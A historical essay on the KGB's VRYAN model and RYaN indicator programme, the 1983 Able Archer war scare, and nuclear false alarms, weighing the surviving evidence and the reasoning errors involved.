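Almost everything public about the model comes from a few pages of *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. An appeals panel declassified parts of it in 2015. According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into operation in 1979. KGB officials had reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, that they could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model.

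Soviet strategists called this balance the "correlation of forces", which included economic and political strength as well as weapons. Military and economic specialists built the model around a database of 40,000 elements, each with its own weight. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee sent secret figures on the state budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined these data into a single number on a scale that set American power at 100.

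| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | American power |
| 70 | Soviet power with a desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Soviet Union safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result for the Soviet Union by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The model's experts thought the Soviet Union was safe with 60% of American power, though they would have liked 70%. Some in the KGB at first expected technological progress to raise the score gradually, but it fell. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

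VRYAN was a weighted index with so many weights that they were very hard to check. A specialist who spent one minute on each of the 40,000 weights would need about 17 weeks of full-time work to review them once. The board did not know what the individual elements were. It had heard only that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. If that is right, the model gave weight to things that win a long war, such as labour and raw materials, although a nuclear exchange might be over before any of them mattered.

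The board gave no margin of error either. If the score could be off by five points in either direction, a result of 45 could mean anything from 40, the critical threshold, to 50, halfway between that threshold and the safe level.

### How weakness became danger

The KGB analysts who used the model assumed that if the United States ever had decisive overall superiority, it might be inclined to attack. A low score was therefore a warning of war by definition, and the model required no information about what American leaders intended.

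In an invented version of the model with two equally weighted parts, Soviet military power is 70% of the American level and the Soviet economy is 30%, so the score is 50. If the economy slips to 20%, the score falls to 45, halfway to the critical threshold of 40, even if the United States has not moved any soldiers or missiles.

The score could also fall without any Soviet decline, because American power always counted as 100. If total American power grew by 3% a year while Soviet power stood still, a score of 50 would drop below 45 in the fourth year and below 40 in the eighth, and ordinary American growth would look like a sign of an approaching attack.

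A score of 45 was weak evidence of a coming attack. Soviet budgets and currency reserves would be much the same whether or not the United States was preparing one. An American arms build-up would lower the score, and a country planning an attack might well build up its arms first, so a low score could be somewhat more likely if an attack was coming than if it wasn't. But countries also build up arms to deter, to bargain or to catch up. A low score was alarming mostly because of the premise that the United States might attack if it gained a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union.

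The premise had some basis, because a state whose forces cannot survive a first strike gives its adversary more reason to consider one, and Soviet forces were vulnerable. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board cited American simulations that approximated the model, in which a surprise attack left the Soviet Union able to deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. VRYAN may therefore have been sound as a rough measure of vulnerability. Vulnerability makes an attack possible, but the model's users needed to know whether anyone was planning one. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union during that time.

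It is also unclear what a score below 40 was supposed to trigger. The board wrote in its summary that the model would warn when Soviet decline might justify a pre-emptive Soviet attack, but in the main text it wrote that the model's main function was to identify situations that might tempt the United States to strike first. The main text also contains a statement that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of falling below 40, but censors removed the beginning of the sentence, so readers cannot tell who said this or how firmly. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and the model was apparently not tied to any military operational plans.

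### What the officers looked for

RYaN tracked observable events. The fullest public list of these events is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in a German translation made for the Stasi, the East German security ministry. It covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

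The KGB built the list from the top down. In the political section, for example, the first task is to discover a decision to attack. Such a decision would require emergency meetings of the US National Security Council, which would bring officials to the White House. One indicator is therefore an unusually large number of official cars parked there, which an officer can count without a source inside the building.

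Historians usually say there were 292 indicators, a figure from a 1986 Stasi document. The 1984 translation has only about 250 numbered entries, more than half of them about political leaders and the armed forces. The 292 figure probably reflects a later or an East German version of the list.

The table sets some of the indicators beside an ordinary event that could produce the same sign.

| Area | Indicator | Possible peacetime cause |
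| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | Many official cars at the White House | A budget dispute, or a crisis somewhere else |
| Politics | Several officials suddenly leave a reception or a ball | An urgent vote |
| Armed forces | Transport aircraft carry large numbers of troops from the United States to Europe | An annual exercise |
| Armed forces | Commanders restrict leave and issue protective gear | An exercise or an inspection |
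| Intelligence | The host country expels Soviet staff | The discovery of a spy |
| Civil defence | A mass campaign for blood donors | A shortage at the hospitals |
| Civil defence | The largest museums close | Repairs |
| Economy | Farmers slaughter livestock in large numbers and the meat goes into long-term storage | A drought, or expensive feed |

Exercises are the most serious problem, because they deliberately imitate real preparations. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a commentary on the East German files by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, gives examples from 1983. NATO's Autumn Forge exercises flew 16,000 American troops to Europe that year, and in the final part, Able Archer 83, participants put on protective equipment and moved to an alternative war headquarters.

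The KGB officers who wrote the list considered some of these innocent explanations, but mostly to set them aside. They suggested that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work" and that NATO might hold units at high readiness under the pretext of an exercise. In a few places they did make allowances, counting unusual activity among NATO's military staffs only if no large command exercise explained it, and growing fuel stocks only if current production did not require them.

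Many of the indicators also share a cause. A president's response to a hostage crisis over a weekend could fill the car park, cancel officials' trips, bring ministers back from holiday and keep their departments working on Sunday. Anyone who treated these four entries on the list as independent evidence would be double counting, even if every observation was correct.

The programme itself could trigger other entries. The KGB listed closer surveillance of Soviet citizens, new travel restrictions on Soviet representatives and the expulsion of Soviet employees as signs of preparation for war. Officers who loiter near government buildings and blood banks are likely to attract the local police, so more collecting could produce more indicators.

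A few entries have almost no peaceful explanation, such as moving the president's family and the vice-president into a nuclear shelter, or fitting nuclear bombs to aircraft that are not normally on alert. These would be strong evidence, but they would also be among the hardest to observe, and some might come too late to serve as strategic warning.

There are good reasons not to dismiss the list as paranoia. Jones thinks the full list makes the programme look more rational than the shortened version historians had before. RYaN's watchers found out about the aircraft from which an American president would have governed during a nuclear war. The CIA was working on a comparable list. Even an odd indicator can be informative if it rarely appears except before an attack. According to US Army training material that Jones cites, an observer could have predicted the start of the 1991 air war against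 Iraq from the number of pizzas delivered to the Pentagon.

Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who comments on the same files, is more critical. He considers the scheme better suited to the age before nuclear weapons, when states had to mobilise armies and prepare their populations. He suspects that the KGB's researchers drew on the German invasion of 1941, and that some indicators, such as the slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared. Lev Shapkin, the deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, saw part of this problem. He told the East Germans in 1984 that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack would not necessarily trigger every measure on the list.

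### Coverage, staff and weights

The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) counted 226 of 292 indicators, or 77%, as covered "to varying degree". Covered meant that someone was in a position to watch for the sign, not that the sign had appeared. The Stasi could watch for much of what might happen around a decision to attack, but the gaps were in critical areas. It had no reliable way of monitoring American strategic nuclear forces, and it wanted better coverage of Western political and military leaders, who would make the decision.

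Covering more of the weak indicators would not have made up for this. Suppose each of the 226 had a 2% chance of appearing in an ordinary week. The officers would see four or five signs of war in an average week, and if the signs were independent, a week with none would come about once every two years. In practice, one exercise would set off many indicators together, and a burst of signs looks more like preparation for war than signs spread evenly over time.

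The remedy is to record how often each sign appears in peacetime. Five years after the KGB launched RYaN, Stasi officers described it as a proven axiom that they could judge unusual events only against a normal situation that they monitored continuously, and they set up a situation room partly for that purpose.

In an appendix to the same document, the Stasi proposed new indicators that counted in both directions, such as either an interruption or a marked increase in Allied soldiers' travel to and from West Berlin. That is reasonable if ordinary traffic then counts as reassurance. But the Stasi also proposed treating it as suspicious if Western intelligence services kept to their usual routine when other events should have made them busier. Under that rule, officers who already expect a crisis can take both activity and calm as confirmation, so the list can easily stop being a test of that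 expectation.

In August 1984, Shapkin told Markus Wolf, the head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, that the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYaN (Wolf, 1984, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*). Fifty of them were in a division the KGB had founded the month before. About 15 people would keep watch around the clock, two to a shift. These posts are probably not those of the 200 employees who reportedly entered data for VRYAN, and neither source connects the two figures.

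Selected officers abroad received one or two tasks in each of the five areas, rather than the list itself, and sent a report every month. Wolf gave secrecy and the wish to avoid boilerplate as the reasons for withholding the list. The second reason was sensible, because an officer with the list could simply repeat its phrases to headquarters.

Nobody seems to have settled how much each indicator should count. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found that the Warsaw Pact services were still arguing in the autumn of 1983 about which indicators to include and how to balance them. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, thought the selection too narrow. Shapkin wanted to keep only the signs that an attacker could not avoid producing, and warned against being deceived by a large number of indicators. Two years later the Stasi was still collecting as many indicators as it could, and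 had only just made identifying the especially convincing "key indicators" a project for the year.

Fischer saw no sign in the files that either service ranked or scored the indicators, or set a total that would trigger a warning. If officers simply counted indicators, a blood drive, a closed museum and a full car park would together count three times as much as the loading of nuclear bombs. Experienced analysts would surely not have read the evidence that way, but a computer would have needed explicit weights to avoid doing so.

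### A working model or a research project?

The American and East German sources differ on how far the KGB had got with the model. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a large model had been running since 1979 and had produced a score of 45 by 1984. The East German files describe no such model or score. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that no central decisions on the surprise-attack problem had yet been made. The Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983) records him speaking of "thousands of characteristics" and seven binders of ideas. A research institute was doing most of the work, and the KGB had not decided where to put the centre that would assess the results. It had given a few assignments to some officers abroad, who reported every two weeks.

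Miles concludes that RYaN was a research and development project in 1983 and for years afterwards. In August 1984 Shapkin warned the East Germans, from Soviet experience, that computer projects could fail unless their designers first fully solved the problems of logic, software and compatibility. In 1986 the Stasi still listed a plan for using computers in early warning as a future task. Miles also quotes Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, who noted in 1985 that American computers often mistook flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks. Zagladin felt that Soviet leaders should be just as sceptical of their own scientists' systems.

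Both accounts could be true if they describe different systems. A model of the balance of power, using secret economic statistics, could have run in Moscow for years without the KGB mentioning it to its allies, while the system for processing indicators was still on paper. The inputs certainly differ, since one set includes currency reserves and the other includes parked cars. Some independent support for such a model comes from Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain. He reported a large computer model that gave numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB.

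Alternatively, an informant may have described a planned system as if it were already in daily use, and American analysts believed the account. Miles treats VRYAN as another name for RYaN. If the two are the same, a working model in 1979 is hard to reconcile with Kryuchkov's binders. Shapkin's warning about failed projects would also be a little surprising from a service that had run a database of 40,000 elements for five years.

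The first explanation seems more likely, mainly because a particular score in a particular year is an odd detail to find in a plan, but the evidence for it is thin. The important reporting on the model reached American intelligence only in the spring of 1987, and censors have removed the identity of the source, so outsiders cannot tell whether the details came from one person or several. CIA analysts at first judged only that the model's existence was "likely". The 1988 estimate called its information incomplete but reliable and consistent. The Advisory Board itself used the word "reportedly" when describing the database, the scale and the monthly reports.

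The East German evidence is better documented, but on this point it is also second-hand, because it shows what Soviet officers chose to tell an ally. Miles describes relations between the KGB and its partner services as mistrustful at times. A monthly report to the Politburo or a list of the model's weights would answer much of the question, but the KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars, and East German foreign intelligence destroyed most of its files shortly before German unification.

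## Whether VRYAN and RYaN raised Soviet fears

Soviet leaders had reasons apart from VRYAN and RYaN to fear an American attack. Their senior commanders had come of age during the German invasion of 1941. In 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defence programme, and NATO prepared to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these missiles would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted that the missile's range was too short to reach Moscow, but the Soviets thought it was longer.

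The fear also came before most of the reports. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of the service that the new American administration was actively preparing for war, and he made military warning the KGB's top priority. He went on to lead the Soviet Union from November 1982 until his death in February 1984. American analysts later concluded that RYaN had grown out of "high-level political concern". If the model and the reports had any effect, they strengthened a fear that already existed.

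### Reports that officers did not believe

Much of the evidence that RYaN raised this fear comes from Gordievsky, a British spy in the KGB who worked at its London station in 1983. By his account, officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they were sceptical of it, and these reports helped sustain the "vicious circle".

The Advisory Board described the same process as a self-reinforcing cycle and gave details from London. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. None of the London officers doing this work believed a surprise attack was close. Two of them told the station head that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected the station was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

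The cycle continued in March 1984, when the head of the station ordered a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The station got the information from a British newspaper but sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message that month after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. Headquarters praised the station for its reporting and singled out an item about a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

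KGB reports usually did not name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow might not have known that the Greenham Common story came from a newspaper. An analyst who also followed the British press could easily have counted the same exercise twice.

The London station, however, often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to remind it. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, later dismissed RYaN as window dressing that amounted to regular reports that some country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. If most of the reports were like that, they should have calmed anyone who applied Bayes' rule to them. Nobody outside the KGB knows whether headquarters gave such reports any weight.

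### A score for trained engineers

The VRYAN model could also have raised fears by giving the leadership an alarming number. In their 1988 estimate, American analysts thought the model's results might have contributed to the "air of immediacy" at KGB headquarters. The Advisory Board suggested that Soviet leaders might have trusted the score because almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the model was supposed to measure scientifically a balance of power that was otherwise confusing.

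This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on the leaders' education, not on any known remarks of theirs about the score. An engineer might equally have asked about the margin of error. The Board itself wrote that the extent to which the model drove the Politburo's thinking "is not clear".

The score may also have added little to what its readers already believed. According to the Board, officers at KGB headquarters generally shared the model's premise about American superiority, and a group of technical advisers had reportedly persuaded Andropov that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind. A low score combined those two beliefs, so anyone who took it as independent confirmation of them was double counting.

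The timing gives a weak test of the model's influence. By 1984 the score had fallen close to the critical threshold, so leaders who relied on it should have grown more afraid. But by the middle of that year, KGB officers in London and Moscow had begun to see the orders about surprise attack as ritualistic. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station raised the subject with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with "a strong Russian expletive". The test is weak because no score for 1985 is public, and because several of the leaders most suspicious of the United States died or lost their posts around that time.

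### Able Archer 83

Most of the argument about the war scare concerns the 1983 Able Archer exercise, which NATO held from 7 to 11 November. Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 exercise's fictional scenario, Warsaw Pact forces invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

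Some details were new that year. NATO tested different procedures for sending nuclear release messages, and the script took its forces through several stages of alert instead of keeping them at general alert throughout, as earlier scripts had. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Anyone listening in could also have misunderstood what participants said about B-52 bombers. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, an overview of the dispute, cites a US Air Force review which found that participants had several times wrongly used the word "strike" for the bombers' role.

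The Soviet response was larger than in earlier years. The Advisory Board reported these measures among others:

- The Soviet air force suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- Some forces went to 30 minutes' readiness around the clock, with priority targets assigned.
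- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions.

The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. It thought at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO attack launched under cover of the exercise. But it found it hard to tell how worried they were, and American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation.

Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness in response, which kept the action loop from repeating. The Board called the decision fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told commanders in Europe how the Soviets might be interpreting NATO's behaviour. Perroots later grew more worried, and a letter he wrote on retiring in 1989 helped prompt the Board's inquiry.

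### Miles's case against a war scare

In his 2020 article, Miles argues that Able Archer 83 did not bring the superpowers near war and that RYaN could not have done so. The programme was still in development during the exercise, and its list of indicators was unfinished. Miles thinks the final version of the list dates from 1986, while Schaefer and colleagues date it to 1984 or 1985. Miles concludes that neither intelligence officers nor politicians would have trusted such a system enough to launch a pre-emptive strike because of it.

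Several people who worked on RYaN had a low opinion of it. East Germany's Markus Wolf called it a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. Gordievsky said Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

Miles also quotes Andropov telling the Stasi's Erich Mielke in July 1981, about two months after the alarming speech to the KGB, that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a ...". Andropov thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. Miles does not quote his next sentence, "Maybe I am wrong", which Fischer includes in his comments on the East German files. Eighteen months later Andropov sounded less sure, telling Warsaw Pact leaders that it was hard to say where extortion ended and actual preparation for a "fateful step" began.

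The Warsaw Pact also understood the exercise well. An East German military overview described much of the script in advance and explained that the escalation to nuclear war served the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. A Soviet General Staff officer later recalled that his colleagues had monitored NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer barely more than a page in its report on that autumn's exercises.

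Finally, the Politburo showed no sign of alarm. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. The next meeting, on 24 November, dealt mainly with the economy. Members also decided that Soviet forces, which had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting within a day of the shootdown, and Miles argues that it would surely have done the same if it had seen signs of a nuclear attack. Andropov was too ill to attend in November, but his bodyguards remembered no emergency visits to his bedside.

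### What the surviving evidence can show

The KGB archive is still largely closed, so neither side has the records that would settle the dispute. Researchers have found no RYaN report from November 1983. Each side relies on other evidence, and the two sets of evidence have different weaknesses.

Gordievsky was in a better position to know what his own station sent to Moscow than what Soviet leaders made of it. Miles shows that many later accounts of a near-war depend on him directly or indirectly, so several books that tell the same story may all rely on his testimony alone. Parts of the Advisory Board's account have the same problem. The board also used other sources, but Gordievsky was one of the most important, and censors have removed many of the source descriptions that would show which claims have independent support.

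The clearest example is an urgent telegram that Gordievsky remembered arriving on 8 or 9 November. He said it reported an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. No copy is public. Mark Kramer, a historian whose argument Miles follows, thinks Gordievsky misinterpreted rumours that KGB officers were passing on. Miles adds that KGB officers at the Soviet embassy in Washington did not recall such a telegram, but this is weak evidence against it if the Advisory Board was right that Moscow sent it to stations in Western Europe. Gordievsky did publish other KGB telegrams, and files from several Warsaw Pact countries broadly confirm what he said about RYaN. This makes him more credible about the programme, but it doesn't confirm the wording of this telegram.

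The Soviet memoirs and interviews come from people closer to the top, and they agree closely. Georgy Kornienko, then first deputy foreign minister, said that Able Archer never came to his attention. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, said that the matter never reached the Politburo. Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior officer on the General Staff, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, and he accused Gordievsky of inventing stories to please the West. But officials may forget, or prefer not to admit that they were frightened. The Advisory Board had a report that Akhromeyev himself called war "imminent" in 1984. This makes the later denials harder to accept without documents, although the report is second-hand and concerns the year after Able Archer, so it doesn't prove that his 1991 account was false.

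The Warsaw Pact files are useful because they were written at the time for the Pact's own side. They are strong evidence that East German and Czechoslovak officers understood the exercise, but weaker evidence about Moscow and about RYaN in 1983. Most of the East German files on RYaN do not discuss Able Archer 83, and the Stasi did not begin systematic collection for the programme until 1985. A surviving set of monthly KGB summaries begins in August 1986. Its writers described Able Archer 87 calmly, as a simulation, but superpower relations had improved greatly by then.

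Sources disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles says that it ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared that the exercise was a disguise for an attack would hardly have relaxed then. The Board says that flights remained suspended until 10 November and that the alert was over by 11 November, the last day of the exercise. If the Board's dates are right, the alert lasted about as long as a cautious commander would have wanted, and Miles's argument is much weaker.

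In *Article Review 1024*, the political scientist Torigian (2021) endorses Miles's conclusion. When the Board's report became public in 2015, many readers took it as proof that Gordievsky had been right. Torigian warns that even a high-level American assessment can be wrong about what foreign leaders believed, and that scholars need the foreign files to check it.

Later releases have strengthened the evidence for an unusual military alert. In 2021 the State Department published documents, including Perroots's letter, that describe Soviet air units in Eastern Europe preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. This American intelligence about the units' actions makes it less likely that the Soviet response was purely routine, but it does not show what the Politburo thought or whether any RYaN report influenced the order.

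### The American estimates of 1984

American analysts had to judge whether Soviet fear was real. They first addressed the question in a national estimate in May 1984, six months after Able Archer. They wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they explained the talk of war mainly as propaganda. In August they repeated the judgement in almost the same words.

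The Advisory Board called these estimates overconfident. The analysts had admitted that they lacked good information about the leadership's state of mind and how the Politburo made decisions, and that they could not yet examine in detail how the Soviets had assessed recent NATO exercises. Yet they treated the limited alert as proof that Moscow had not expected an attack, when it could also have been a careful attempt to prepare without provoking one. When they had no information about a unit, they were also inclined to assume that it had not raised its readiness.

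The CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a different view in June 1984. Casey attached a long list of unusual Soviet measures and pointed out that many were expensive, such as ending the loan of military trucks for the harvest. Propaganda costs little, so expensive measures are better evidence of real concern. Reagan found the list "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, was less convinced, partly because he knew, as Soviet leaders did not, that the United States had no intention of attacking, and he found it hard to believe that anyone could think otherwise.

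Miles thinks the 1984 analysts reached the right conclusion, but the Board's criticism can be valid even if they did. An analyst who reports a probability of 99% when the evidence supports 70% is overconfident, even if the judgement turns out to be correct. The Board conceded that a reasonable analyst in 1984 might have thought propaganda or a power struggle the most likely explanation, and that some of its own confidence came from information that arrived later. Its main complaint was that the analysts did not tell the president how dangerous it would be if their estimates were wrong.

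Although the Board acknowledged that some of the Soviet measures had harmless explanations individually, it read them together as a pattern. That can be sound, because many odd events at once are less likely to be a coincidence, but it can also repeat the mistake of RYaN's compilers if the events share a cause. A general programme to make Soviet forces less vulnerable, for instance, could account for faster submarine launches, new ammunition bunkers and larger exercises without anyone expecting an attack that year.

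### Did the loop exist in collection?

It probably did, at least in London. The details are specific and unflattering to the officers involved, and they fit the KGB's known instructions, which required regular reports and rewarded alarming ones.

Miles's strongest argument, that the computer system was unfinished, does not refute this claim. An unfinished system could not have produced a reliable warning, but the collection loop required only a telegram asking for signs of war and an officer who wanted to comply. Miles himself writes that preliminary instructions went to some stations abroad in February 1983. The professionals' distrust does not refute the claim either, because Gordievsky's account is that officers sent reports they did not believe.

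The loop's extent beyond London is less certain. Moscow praised the Czechoslovak service even more warmly for its contributions, which suggests that the incentives were similar elsewhere. But there is no comparable public testimony from any other station about what its officers privately thought.

### Did it reach the leaders?

The KGB certainly had a way to get information to Andropov. In September 1983 Kryuchkov told Mielke that Andropov, officially on holiday, spent half of each day reading information, including the KGB's. But there is no RYaN report that Andropov is known to have read, and no decision that is known to have followed from one. The same is true of the monthly scores that the Politburo reportedly received from VRYAN.

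The direct evidence of what leaders thought suggests worry more than panic. In May 1983 Andropov asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, to assess American intentions. Gromyko told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies would oppose a first strike. The minutes may be incomplete evidence of the leaders' views, because the Advisory Board had information that only a few Politburo members discussed security. Robert Gates, who then ran the CIA's analysis, later concluded that the Soviets had not been "crying wolf". He thought their fear of the situation was real, though they may not have expected an attack that November.

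Events after 1984 suggest that the reports had only limited influence on Soviet leaders. Fischer, using the East German files, shows that RYaN was expanding, with a new division and hundreds of planned posts, although Gordievsky thought it had begun to wind down by the middle of that year. It went on producing monthly reports until at least April 1989. During the same period, Soviet leaders returned to arms talks and fear of a surprise attack faded, which would be unlikely if more reporting reliably produced more fear.

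RYaN was therefore more likely a result of the leaders' fear than its cause. The programme may still have prolonged or intensified the fear in 1983, particularly inside the KGB. In January 1984 Kryuchkov told his officers that the danger of nuclear war had reached "dangerous proportions". The case that VRYAN raised Soviet fears is even weaker, since it rests on a plausible mechanism and an American judgement that an effect was possible.

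### Did it bring war close?

The claim that RYaN nearly led to war has the least support. Soviet forces did not go on general alert, and American intelligence saw no broad mobilisation. The Politburo's records show no discussion of an attack, and the East Germans had a good spy inside NATO. For RYaN to have nearly led to war, its reports would have had to convince leaders that an attack was coming, and those leaders would then have had to consider striking first. No public document shows that either happened.

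The unusual alert may still have been dangerous. Moving nuclear weapons and holding aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness leaves less time to correct an error, even if the leaders who ordered it thought an attack unlikely. The Board worried about a series of badly timed coincidences or faulty intelligence during the exercise. Its worry about the small margin for error could be justified even if no one in Moscow came close to ordering an attack.

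Torigian also questions how much the peaceful outcome proves. He compares tension between the superpowers to kindling and the exercise to a match. Able Archer was an annual event that Soviet observers expected and largely understood, so it may have been a weak match. Their restraint during a familiar exercise, even in a tense year, is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a less familiar event.

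Torigian notes that Reagan's belief in Soviet fear helped persuade him to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to reassure them. He may have overestimated their fear, but he responded with reassurance, which lowers the danger in the action loop.

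## Other warnings on record: alarms doubted and attacks missed

Historians still lack the Soviet files that would show how VRYAN and RYaN affected their readers. For some other warnings, they know fairly well what was reported, who believed it and what happened next. Those cases show how much people's response to a warning depends on what they already believed. In three nuclear false alarms, officers rightly doubted a machine that reported an attack. Leaders and intelligence chiefs also doubted good evidence before several real attacks.

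### Alarms doubted

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the common explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, as a distortion.

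The simulated raid looked like the attack officers had trained for, but according to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension between the superpowers made them sceptical. They checked the display against data from the sensors. In *NORAD False Alarm*, the White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded a memo in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. Officers at other command posts noticed the mismatch within a minute, and officials judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

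In the meantime, at least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Wright writes that bomber crews were sent to their planes. Carter's beliefs played no part because the alarm never reached him. He wrote on Brown's memo that he should have heard about it immediately, according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*.

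The alarm of 3 June 1980 was much less convincing. At about 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence did not resemble a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s in the routine messages NORAD sent to test its lines.

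Officers doubted the alarm, but the military still acted on it. Standing instructions required the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, so crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A Soviet observer would have seen the same preparations whether or not American officers believed the alarm, so the action loop can start without anyone being afraid. When journalists asked whether one side's false alarm could set off a chain reaction, a US defence official would not rule it out, according to the National Security Archive.

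Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet centre for early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983, when its computer reported one American missile and then four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he had ten minutes to decide. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the operators who watched the satellite's images could not see any missiles. He reported the alert as a false alarm. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

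*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) lists several reasons why Petrov doubted the alarm. He thought an attack without a preceding crisis was unlikely, even in that tense autumn. He also knew the system was new and unreliable, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Seeing so few missiles can be very strong evidence against an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one real attack in 1,000 would begin with five missiles, and that one false alarm in ten would show five. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds that the attack is real by 100, whatever those odds were before.

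But the same reasoning would have misled Petrov if the display had shown a massive raid, as NORAD's did in 1979. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false detections. Podvig's account makes this less likely. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. On an alarm alone, leaders would at most have sent a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. The alarm had probably gone up the chain of command automatically, and Podvig thinks others would have recognised it as false. He considers the danger of the incident "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov's judgement was right, but it was probably not the only thing that prevented a war.

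### From minutes to weeks

These alarms all concerned tactical warning, and the most useful check was to compare the processed display with the raw data. This check works whatever an officer believes about the adversary. In strategic warning, an analyst can do something similar by tracing a model's score back to the reports behind it. This would expose a faulty program or a report counted twice, but it would not reveal what the adversary's leaders intend, because no sensor detects a decision to attack.

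A machine's reported confidence also needs the same care in both settings. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his superior that a month before the NORAD alarm, a radar had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off the coast of Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Like the "highest" reliability on Petrov's screen, its rating described how well a signal matched what the program was designed to detect, without taking into account how rarely anyone attacks.

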